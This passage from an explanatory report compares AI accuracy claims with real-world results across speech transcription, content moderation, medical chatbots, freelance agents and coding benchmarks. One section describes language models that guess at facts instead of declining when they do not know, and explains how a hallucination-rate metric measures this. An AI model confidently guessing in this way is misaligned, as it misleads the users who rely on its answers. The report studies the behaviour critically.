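OpenAI did change the software. It added an optional setting to Whisper's public code that skips long silences when the program suspects an invention, and when the aphasia researchers reran their problem clips in December 2023, most of the invented text was gone. Others have found further remedies:

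- The 2025 study of non-speech sounds compiled a list of Whisper's favorite inventions, so that software can look for them and delete them. (A filter of this kind might also delete a "thank you" that somebody really said.)
- *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of the model, produced no harmful inventions on the aphasia recordings, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.
- Aparin's team adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran, which cut invented text on their sounds from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

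A fix helps only people whose software includes it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, so its defects may spread to them. But *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that one such model, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

### What people do when the machine doesn't understand

Error rates capture little of the work users do to keep them down. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed and interviewed 215 people on the Gulf Coast and in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson, most of them Black, Latino or Native American. When a system failed to recognize what they said, 83% repeated themselves. Outside Atlanta, where the questions were slightly different, about 70% spoke more slowly or more loudly. One participant on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I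 use it." The African American users in Mengesha and colleagues' earlier diary study also changed how they spoke to be understood.

Some participants blamed themselves even though they knew the software was at fault. One participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." About 27% said voice technology made them self-conscious about their speech.

Half of the participants said that they stopped using the technology when it failed. Since all of them had also reported using it regularly, many must have meant that they gave up only on that occasion. The survey had no comparison group of people with mainstream accents, who also repeat themselves and give up at times. The researchers also recruited partly through flyers and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. The interviews are good evidence that these burdens exist and of what they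 feel like, but poor evidence of how much heavier they are for one group than for another.

Most participants expected less than claims of human parity suggested. Only 28% expected a system to understand them every time, while 54% expected it to do so about three-quarters of the time. Three-quarters of participants said they would give voice recordings to help improve the systems.

### Work, hiring and the courts

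In the tutoring study, a transcription gap changed the assessment of tutors' work. A second program counted the useful teaching moves in Whisper's transcripts, such as asking a student to explain an answer, and showed each tutor the count.

| Share of utterances with a teaching move | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Program, reading human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
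| Program, reading Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Human coders counted more good teaching by the Black tutors than by the white tutors, though the difference could be due to chance. That lead almost vanished when Whisper transcribed the lessons, because the program missed more of the Black tutors' good teaching. The organization used the feedback for coaching, not evaluation, and Ezema's team did not study whether any tutor lost anything as a result. If an employer used the same software to decide pay, such errors would cost tutors money.

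Koenecke and colleagues warned in 2020 that such losses could occur when employers score recorded interviews automatically or courts transcribe hearings by machine. They inferred this from the error rates and did not report a case. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for a promotion after a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleges that the platform's speech recognition works worse for deaf and nonwhite speakers. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment for this interview. The dispute shows how hard it can be for applicants to learn whether AI was used to assess them.

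Human court reporters, the alternative to automatic transcription in court, also have trouble with dialect. In 2019, Taylor Jones and colleagues published a test of 27 working court reporters in Philadelphia, who transcribed recorded sentences of African American English. Reporters must show at least 95% accuracy to be certified, but they got about 83% of the words in these sentences right. A court that refused automatic transcription because of the 2020 audit might therefore be keeping a system with a similar flaw. It would have to test both on its own witnesses to find out which made fewer mistakes.

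## Content moderation: company statistics, internal documents and the 2020 switch to automation

In February 2018 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, announced software that could detect 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos "with 99.995% accuracy". In April Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Congress that AI flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaida material his company took down. Neither figure came from a public benchmark, so outsiders couldn't check it.

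### The Home Office's 99.995%

The Home Office paid a London company, ASI Data Science, £600,000 for the software. Flood (2018) reports that the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, was considering making its use compulsory by law. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the developers trained the software on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos, and any platform could run it on uploads so that most propaganda videos never appeared online. The Home Office especially wanted to help smaller companies. It had counted more than 400 platforms that Islamic State supporters used in 2017, and many could not afford to build their own tools.

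The announcement doesn't define "accuracy", but it gives an example. If the software analyzed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need a human to look at them. That fits a false alarm rate of 0.005%.

Suppose that one uploaded video in 100,000 is propaganda. A million uploads then include ten such videos, and the software catches 9.4 of them on average. It also raises about 50 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) is

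9.4 / (9.4 + 50) ≈ 16%

The share rises to 65% if one video in 10,000 is propaganda, and falls below 2% if only one in a million is. The Home Office did not say how common propaganda was.

A tool whose alarms are correct 16% of the time could still be very useful. On a platform with five million uploads a day, it would flag 47 of 50 propaganda videos and about 250 harmless ones, few enough for a small team to check. But if the platform blocked every flagged video automatically, more than four in five of the blocked videos would be harmless.

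Establishing such a low false alarm rate also requires a large test. Even with no false alarms on 60,000 harmless videos, a tester could only just rule out a rate above 0.005% with 95% confidence. The announcement doesn't give the number of harmless videos in the test or specify whether the 94% came from videos the software had not seen in training.

The Home Office (2018) listed coverage by eight national news organizations, including the BBC, The Guardian and The Times. At least one headline elsewhere, SiliconANGLE's *UK government says its AI can spot online extremist propaganda* (2018), mixed up the two percentages. It gave the tool "94% accuracy", which would mean 60,000 mistakes per million videos, far more than the government had claimed.

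### What Zuckerberg told Congress

At a U.S. Senate hearing on April 10, 2018, Zuckerberg cited the detection of terrorist propaganda as a success, saying that AI flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaida content "that we take down" before any human saw it. He said hate speech was much harder because software has to understand slurs and nuance in many languages. He was optimistic that AI could handle some of that nuance in five to ten years, but said that "today, we are just not there" and that moderation had "a higher error rate than I am happy with".

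Zuckerberg repeated the 99% figure the next day (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). Representative Susan Brooks replied that people had found Islamic State content on Facebook as recently as March 29, including a video of an execution. Both statements can be true, since the figure covers only content that Facebook removed. When other members asked about illegal opioid sales, Zuckerberg also offered AI as the long-term answer. He said that even 20,000 reviewers could not look at everything, so Facebook needed tools that would find such posts before anyone reported them.

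Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* reported that Facebook's algorithms already found and deleted 99% of the two groups' propaganda, omitting the qualifier "that we take down". The Counter Extremism Project's *CEP On Facebook Senate Hearing* called Zuckerberg's claims false. The Project regularly found extremist content on Facebook, but this disproves only the magazine's version of the figure. Zuckerberg may have encouraged that version. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes him telling the House committee that AI could find and remove 99% of the two groups' content "in our system", without limiting the figure to what Facebook took down.

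### A rate that leaves out what the software missed

Facebook published the same kind of figure for hate speech every quarter. The proactive rate is the share of the content a platform acted on that it found before any user reported it:

proactive rate = removals the platform found first / all removals

The proactive rate does not count posts that nobody found. If a platform removes 100 hateful posts, 95 of them before a user complains, its proactive rate is 95% whether it missed 10 others or 10,000.

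The proactive rate can go up when a platform removes less. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages, and the platform removes 300 that its software found and 200 that users reported. Its proactive rate is 60%, and it has removed 5% of the hateful messages. If it instead assigns fewer people to user reports and removes only 10 of the reported messages, its proactive rate is 97%, but it has removed only 3.1% of the hateful messages.

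In 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in October 2021. These changes made its moderation software look more successful in the company's public statistics. This account comes from the start of the Journal's report, as reproduced in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

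Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) correctly defines the rate as a share "of the hate speech we removed", and puts it at 23.6% for the last quarter of 2017. By late 2020 it was above 94%, and some journalists mistook this for a share of all hate speech. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook's A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*, wrote that the systems could automatically flag more than 94% of hate speech on the company's sites, though he also quoted Facebook's chief technology officer as saying that technology could not solve all these problems. Ars Technica, in a passage Kissane quotes, wrote that algorithms caught about 95% of hate speech on Facebook before anyone could report it. Kissane also criticizes Axios, but its report gave the number of posts Facebook had acted on and applied the 95% to those, which is close to what the company had said.

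Facebook's employees estimated that the systems caught much less. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement.

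Those estimates are based on views, but some of the documents give estimates based on posts. Kissane quotes an estimate that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech posted. It comes from a memo that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to the US financial regulator. The two measures can differ a lot, because a few posts may get most of the views, but both give figures far below 94%. A reader who took Kahn's sentence literally would have expected the software to catch about 19 times as much hate speech as it did by the most favorable internal estimate.

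### The company's reply

Guy Rosen (2021), the executive in charge of this work, denied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company had misrepresented its progress. He acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence was 0.05%, or five views in 10,000, and had fallen by almost half in nine months.

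| Measure | Share of what? | Facebook, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Hate speech the company removed | Over 97% |
| Internal estimate | Views of all hate speech | 3–5% |
| Prevalence | Views of all content | 0.05% |

All three figures can be correct. Rosen argued that deletion was only part of the work. When the software suspected hate speech but wasn't sure, Facebook showed the post to fewer people or sent it to a reviewer. It set a high threshold for automatic deletion because a lower one would remove more posts condemning hate speech or describing the writer's own experience of it. The low removal figure therefore resulted partly from a choice about which errors to avoid. A memo Kissane quotes describes deleting posts automatically only at a setting where 95% of deletions would be correct, and predicts that this would never make "much of a dent".

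Prevalence is the best of the three for judging what an average user sees. At 0.05%, someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. But prevalence is low partly because most posts are about other things, so it is a poor measure of how much of the hate speech the software finds. Rosen credited AI with a significant part of the recent drop, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of other changes.

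A worldwide average can also hide places where moderation hardly works. An internal study quoted by Kissane found that Facebook acted on only 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

Rosen's post did not end the confusion. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI now removed more than 97% of content "deemed hateful or dangerous". This is wrong even if "deemed" means "removed by Facebook", because the proactive rate counts posts that Facebook found first, and a human reviewer may have decided to remove them.

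### When the moderators went home

In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic forced platforms to send many of their moderators home. This created a natural experiment, an unplanned change that lets researchers compare results before and after. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let software remove more videos without human review, even though this would take down more harmless ones. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

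The table uses counts from Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter number of reinstated videos comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
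| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, so about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

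The total number of mistakes is unknown, but it is at least 161,000, the number of removals YouTube itself later judged wrong. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, the total would be 5.7 million. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, though many people whose videos were wrongly removed may not have appealed.

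The comparison isn't a clean test of software against people, because YouTube also changed its tolerance for mistakes, people uploaded different videos during lockdowns, and the first quarter already included the last two weeks of March. But it does show how much the earlier results had depended on reviewers. YouTube said that in a normal quarter, reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged.

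YouTube had expected more mistakes. It generally didn't issue a strike, a penalty that can lead to a user losing their account, if no human had reviewed the video. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. By September it was bringing moderators back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's report, by Barker and Murphy, which describes the software as an overzealous censor.

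Facebook's experience that spring shows the opposite problem. According to its enforcement report for the second quarter, the number of hate speech posts it acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, and the proactive rate from 89% to 95%. But it acted on only 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million, because it relied heavily on human reviewers for those posts. Anyone who followed only the hate speech figures would have thought the company was managing well without its reviewers.

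### Harmless posts in African American English

A moderation system can also make more mistakes with one group's language than with another's. In 2019 *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, tested programs trained on two large collections of tweets that people had labeled for abuse. The program trained on one collection flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in language more typical of white users. For the program trained on the other collection, the figures were 26% and 5%.

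They also tested sentences on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a comment is likely to seem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although in African American English the second sentence can mean the same as the first.

Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Ingmar Weber published a similar study that year, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained programs on five sets of labeled tweets and ran them on other tweets in African American English and in standard American English. All five showed bias, and some of the programs flagged the tweets in African American English more than twice as often as the others. The gap tended to persist when they compared only tweets that contained the same potentially offensive word.

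These gaps arose because the moderation programs had learned from people who misjudged the words, whereas the gaps in transcription came from errors in recognizing sounds. Labelers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them it was probably in African American English. A test that uses the original labels as its answer key can't reveal this problem. It counts a program as correct when it repeats the labelers' mistakes, so even the 46% may be too low.

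Neither study tested the systems that Facebook or YouTube used, and both relied on software to estimate a tweet's dialect. But they show that a program can score well overall and still delete ordinary conversation among the people hate speech rules are meant to protect.

### Meta changes course

In January 2025, nearly seven years after Zuckerberg's testimony, his company, now called Meta, decided that its automated systems were removing too much. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, which would mean hundreds of thousands of wrong removals a day. Meta would now use automated detection mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would wait for a user to report a post. It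 also relaxed some of its rules on posts about immigration and gender, and ended its fact-checking program in the United States.

In its next enforcement report, for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Both changes are small in absolute terms, though the second is an increase of more than a quarter. They are what one would expect if Meta had accepted more missed violations in return for fewer false alarms.

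Wrongful bans continued even for the severe violations on which Meta still used automation. In the summer of 2025, BBC News reported that Meta had banned Instagram users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 signed a petition about wrongful bans. Meta acknowledged a fault that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider increase in mistakes. The petition doesn't establish how many bans were wrong, but these cases show that some false alarms do far more harm than others. Having a joke removed is a nuisance, while these users were accused of a terrible crime and described losing years of messages and photographs. Some also lost income.

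### Error rates under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by language, which could expose failures that a worldwide average hides.

A moderation system's error rate depends on how the company counts errors. Dividing the number of videos YouTube reinstated in the spring of 2020 by all removals gives an error rate of 1.4%, while dividing it by appeals gives 50%. Neither rate includes harmful videos that the software missed. To measure errors properly, a company would have to draw random samples of both what its software removed and what it left up, and have skilled people judge them without knowing the software's decisions.

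The law also created a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision and whether they used automation. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analyzed the 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own reports. They found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. The European Commission has since introduced standard reporting templates, with the first reports due in early 2026. The templates make the reports easier to compare, but an error rate based on one company's appeals still isn't comparable with one based on another company's random checks.

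### Scanning for child abuse images

European lawmakers have also debated accuracy figures since 2022, when the Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. The proposal's impact assessment cited Thorn, a nonprofit that develops detection software. At one setting, 99.9% of the images Thorn's program flagged were abuse images, and it still found 80% of the abuse images in the test data. The assessment also cited an accuracy of 88% for a Microsoft tool that detects adults grooming children in text conversations, meaning that 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged were harmless.

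Both figures are positive predictive values, so they would be lower where abuse is rarer than in the material the companies used. If half of the images in Thorn's test were abuse images, the program must have flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. If it scanned a million private pictures, ten of which were abuse images, it would find eight of them and wrongly flag about 800 others, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The test may have had a different mix, but a messaging service would almost certainly have a far smaller share of abuse images.

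Irish police received 4,192 reports of suspected child abuse material in 2020 from the American clearinghouse that collects such reports from technology companies, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. Police confirmed 852 of them (about 20%) as child abuse material and classed 471 (about 11%) as false positives. In 2024 Germany's federal police judged that 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports they received did not concern a crime under German law.

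These records show that the 99.9% figure did not indicate how many reports would be useful to the police. They don't measure any program's accuracy, because they mix reports from several detection methods, including user reports and the matching of files against known abuse images, which makes far fewer mistakes than guessing about new ones. A picture can also be reportable in the United States but legal in Germany. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a negotiating position that would allow companies to scan voluntarily instead of requiring them to.

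### Language models as moderators

Companies can now give a language model a rule and ask whether a post breaks it, instead of training a program on thousands of labeled examples. This could help with the nuance that Zuckerberg had said was five to ten years away. *Watch Your Language* (Deepak Kumar, Yousef AbuHashem and Zakir Durumeric, 2023) tested the idea with the rules of 95 Reddit communities. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed with the human moderators' decisions 64% of the time in the median community, and 83% of the comments it flagged were ones the moderators had removed. The 83% figure would be lower in a community where a smaller share of comments break the rules than in the researchers' sample.

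More recent models did better on an easier task. In 2025 researchers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, compared human reviewers with several models on 1,500 videos. The people had an F1 score of 0.98 and the best model, from Google, had 0.91, but the people cost many times more. An advertiser might reasonably accept the lower score, because a mistake only puts an advertisement beside the wrong video or keeps it off a harmless one. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the scores no longer reflect what language models can do.

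In a 2025 study, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people to seven moderation systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, which a single model's score can't show, and the disagreements were larger for some groups than for others. A platform that replaced one system with another could therefore change whom it protects without changing its rules.

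## Language models: exam scores compared with results in use

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, but a worried person may leave out the most important symptom.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

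The researchers randomly divided 1,298 British adults into four groups. Three groups each used a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
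| Model, at some point in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users at naming a condition. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did about equally well at choosing a response, and were right 43% of the time overall.

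Some accuracy was lost because users gave the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began this way, though in seven of those the user added symptoms later. More accuracy was lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users couldn't tell which to keep. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct.

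Some of the errors came from the model. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to it in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean's team also tested the models on 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The team then tried replacing the users with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

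The 95% average for the models alone also overstates their usefulness. A patient mainly needs to know whether to stay home, see a doctor or call an ambulance, and the models alone got this right only 56% of the time. Even if users had passed on every detail and followed every recommendation, their accuracy on that question would have risen by about 13 points.

The participants were imagining an illness, so they may have tried less hard than people in pain, though they had a written description to copy from. The study can't show how newer models would do. A model that asked better questions might get more of the relevant details, and users might miss less of its advice if it gave a single clear recommendation.

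Language models from the same period have helped clinicians at work. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues, from the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had a GPT-4o-based assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The assistant read the clinicians' notes and warned them if something looked wrong, so they didn't have to work out what to ask. They were also trained to judge its advice, unlike the members of the public in Bean's study.

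### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, models that can use a computer to carry out a task, on 240 projects that professionals had completed. Most came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements and architectural drawings, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's.

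In an October 2025 test of 240 projects, the best agent automated six, or 2.5%. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GDPval, a test of shorter tasks, such as writing and administrative work, from many occupations. Models came close to human experts on that test. Both tests used real kinds of work, but managers who had read about only one would have planned very differently depending on which one it was.

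The automation rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the newest version had reached 41.3% by November. The 2025 paper had described most economically valuable remote work as "far beyond" the agents' capabilities. That fairly described the results, but anyone who took it as a forecast for the next few years was badly wrong within 13 months.

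Part of the increase came from a better setup. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. Businesses can use a similar setup, so the higher rate is relevant to deployment decisions, but the increase overstates how much the models themselves improved.

The company's table also allows a comparison with exam-type scores. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions, and OSWorld tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs.

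| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | OSWorld 2.1 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 79.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 89.3% | 41.3% |

The best model on the exam was also the best at freelance work, but exam scores were a poor guide to how much the models differed at that work. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by more than ten points on the exam but by only half a point on the freelance projects. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by about nine points, while the automation rate more than doubled.

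The 41.3% automation rate applies only to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. Mazeika's team left out projects that required talking to the client, as well as some kinds of programming that evaluators couldn't easily check. A client would also have to notice when the other 59% of projects fell short, which can be hard. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

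Software cannot yet reliably replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then overestimated the automation rates of newer models, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when the human evaluators gave it 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% when they gave it 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so, as with ImageNet, the rankings were more reliable than the absolute scores.

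*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two models that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. An employer may therefore find the best model useful but still need to supervise its work.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests determine whether the fix works. In March 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the people who maintain such projects would accept the fixes (METR, 2026).

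Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would not have accepted about half of the fixes that had passed the tests. They objected to poor style, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, a failure to solve the original problem.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than their scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points.

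METR gave each model one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so it didn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation. They still show why a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean that a company could leave 60% of its repairs to the model.

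Automated tests can also reject good code. OpenAI has pointed out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a fix that failed the tests but that maintainers judged valid.

### Do developers work faster?

METR also measured how AI affects developers' speed. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had sped them up. At the time, the best models could already solve roughly 40% to 50% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

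This result became well known, and METR (2026) tried to update it with a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include no change, and the one for the original developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

The bigger problem for METR's study was that developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI saved the most time, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers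 less willing to work without AI.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown was by then too pessimistic an estimate. But its data were only very weak evidence of how large the speedup was. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that posts soon claimed the new research showed an 18% productivity boost, a figure METR itself considered unreliable.

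In a newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants worked on the same task, so none could hold back tasks best suited to AI. They had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it shows the benefit of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

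*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and more independent agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' output rose by less. With agents, the cause was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This fits the METR maintainers' finding that much AI code works but isn't acceptable as written, although Chen and Stratton studied companies rather than volunteer projects.

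### Guessing

A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so accuracy gives developers no reason to discourage it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that also measures how often models guess. What it calls the hallucination rate is

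hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other a rate of 4%. On the other 40 questions, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16, while the second gives about two wrong answers and declines 38. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but when they give an answer, the first is right 71% of the time and the second 97%. A librarian who checks every answer might prefer the model that guesses more, because a wrong guess may still suggest where to look, but a pharmacist who can't check every answer should prefer the one that declines more.

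The hallucination rate is no better than accuracy as a single measure of readiness. It doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. A buyer needs both numbers, as well as a test on questions from the buyer's own field, since a model may guess more about some subjects than others.

### How companies announce results now

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it compared the model's scores with people's on several exams, and reported a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Two years later, OpenAI's chief executive likened GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. These comparisons are broader than Microsoft's 2016 claim about telephone calls, because readers may expect the model to do everything a lawyer or scientist can.

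In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced physicians averaged 20%. The physicians had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Doctors normally look things up and consult each other on hard cases, so the low human baseline again had little to do with medical ability. Microsoft disclosed the restrictions in the announcement, an improvement on its 2016 speech recognition announcement, which left out the higher error rate on calls between friends and relatives.

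Recent announcements also make claims about finished work. When it announced Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used it to update a 50-million-line program in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in black hole physics and three working electronic devices designed from scratch. A buyer can learn more about what a model can do from these examples than from an exam score, but not how often it succeeds, because a company naturally chooses successes to publicize.

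The tables that accompany such claims give more of the test conditions than the announcements of 2015 to 2018 did. Anthropic reports the models' effort level and whether their safety filters were on. It compares Fable 5.2 with other companies' models on most of the tests, including one on business workflows where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher, 53.9% to 51.4%. It also reports that its best generally available model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which means the model failed on most projects.

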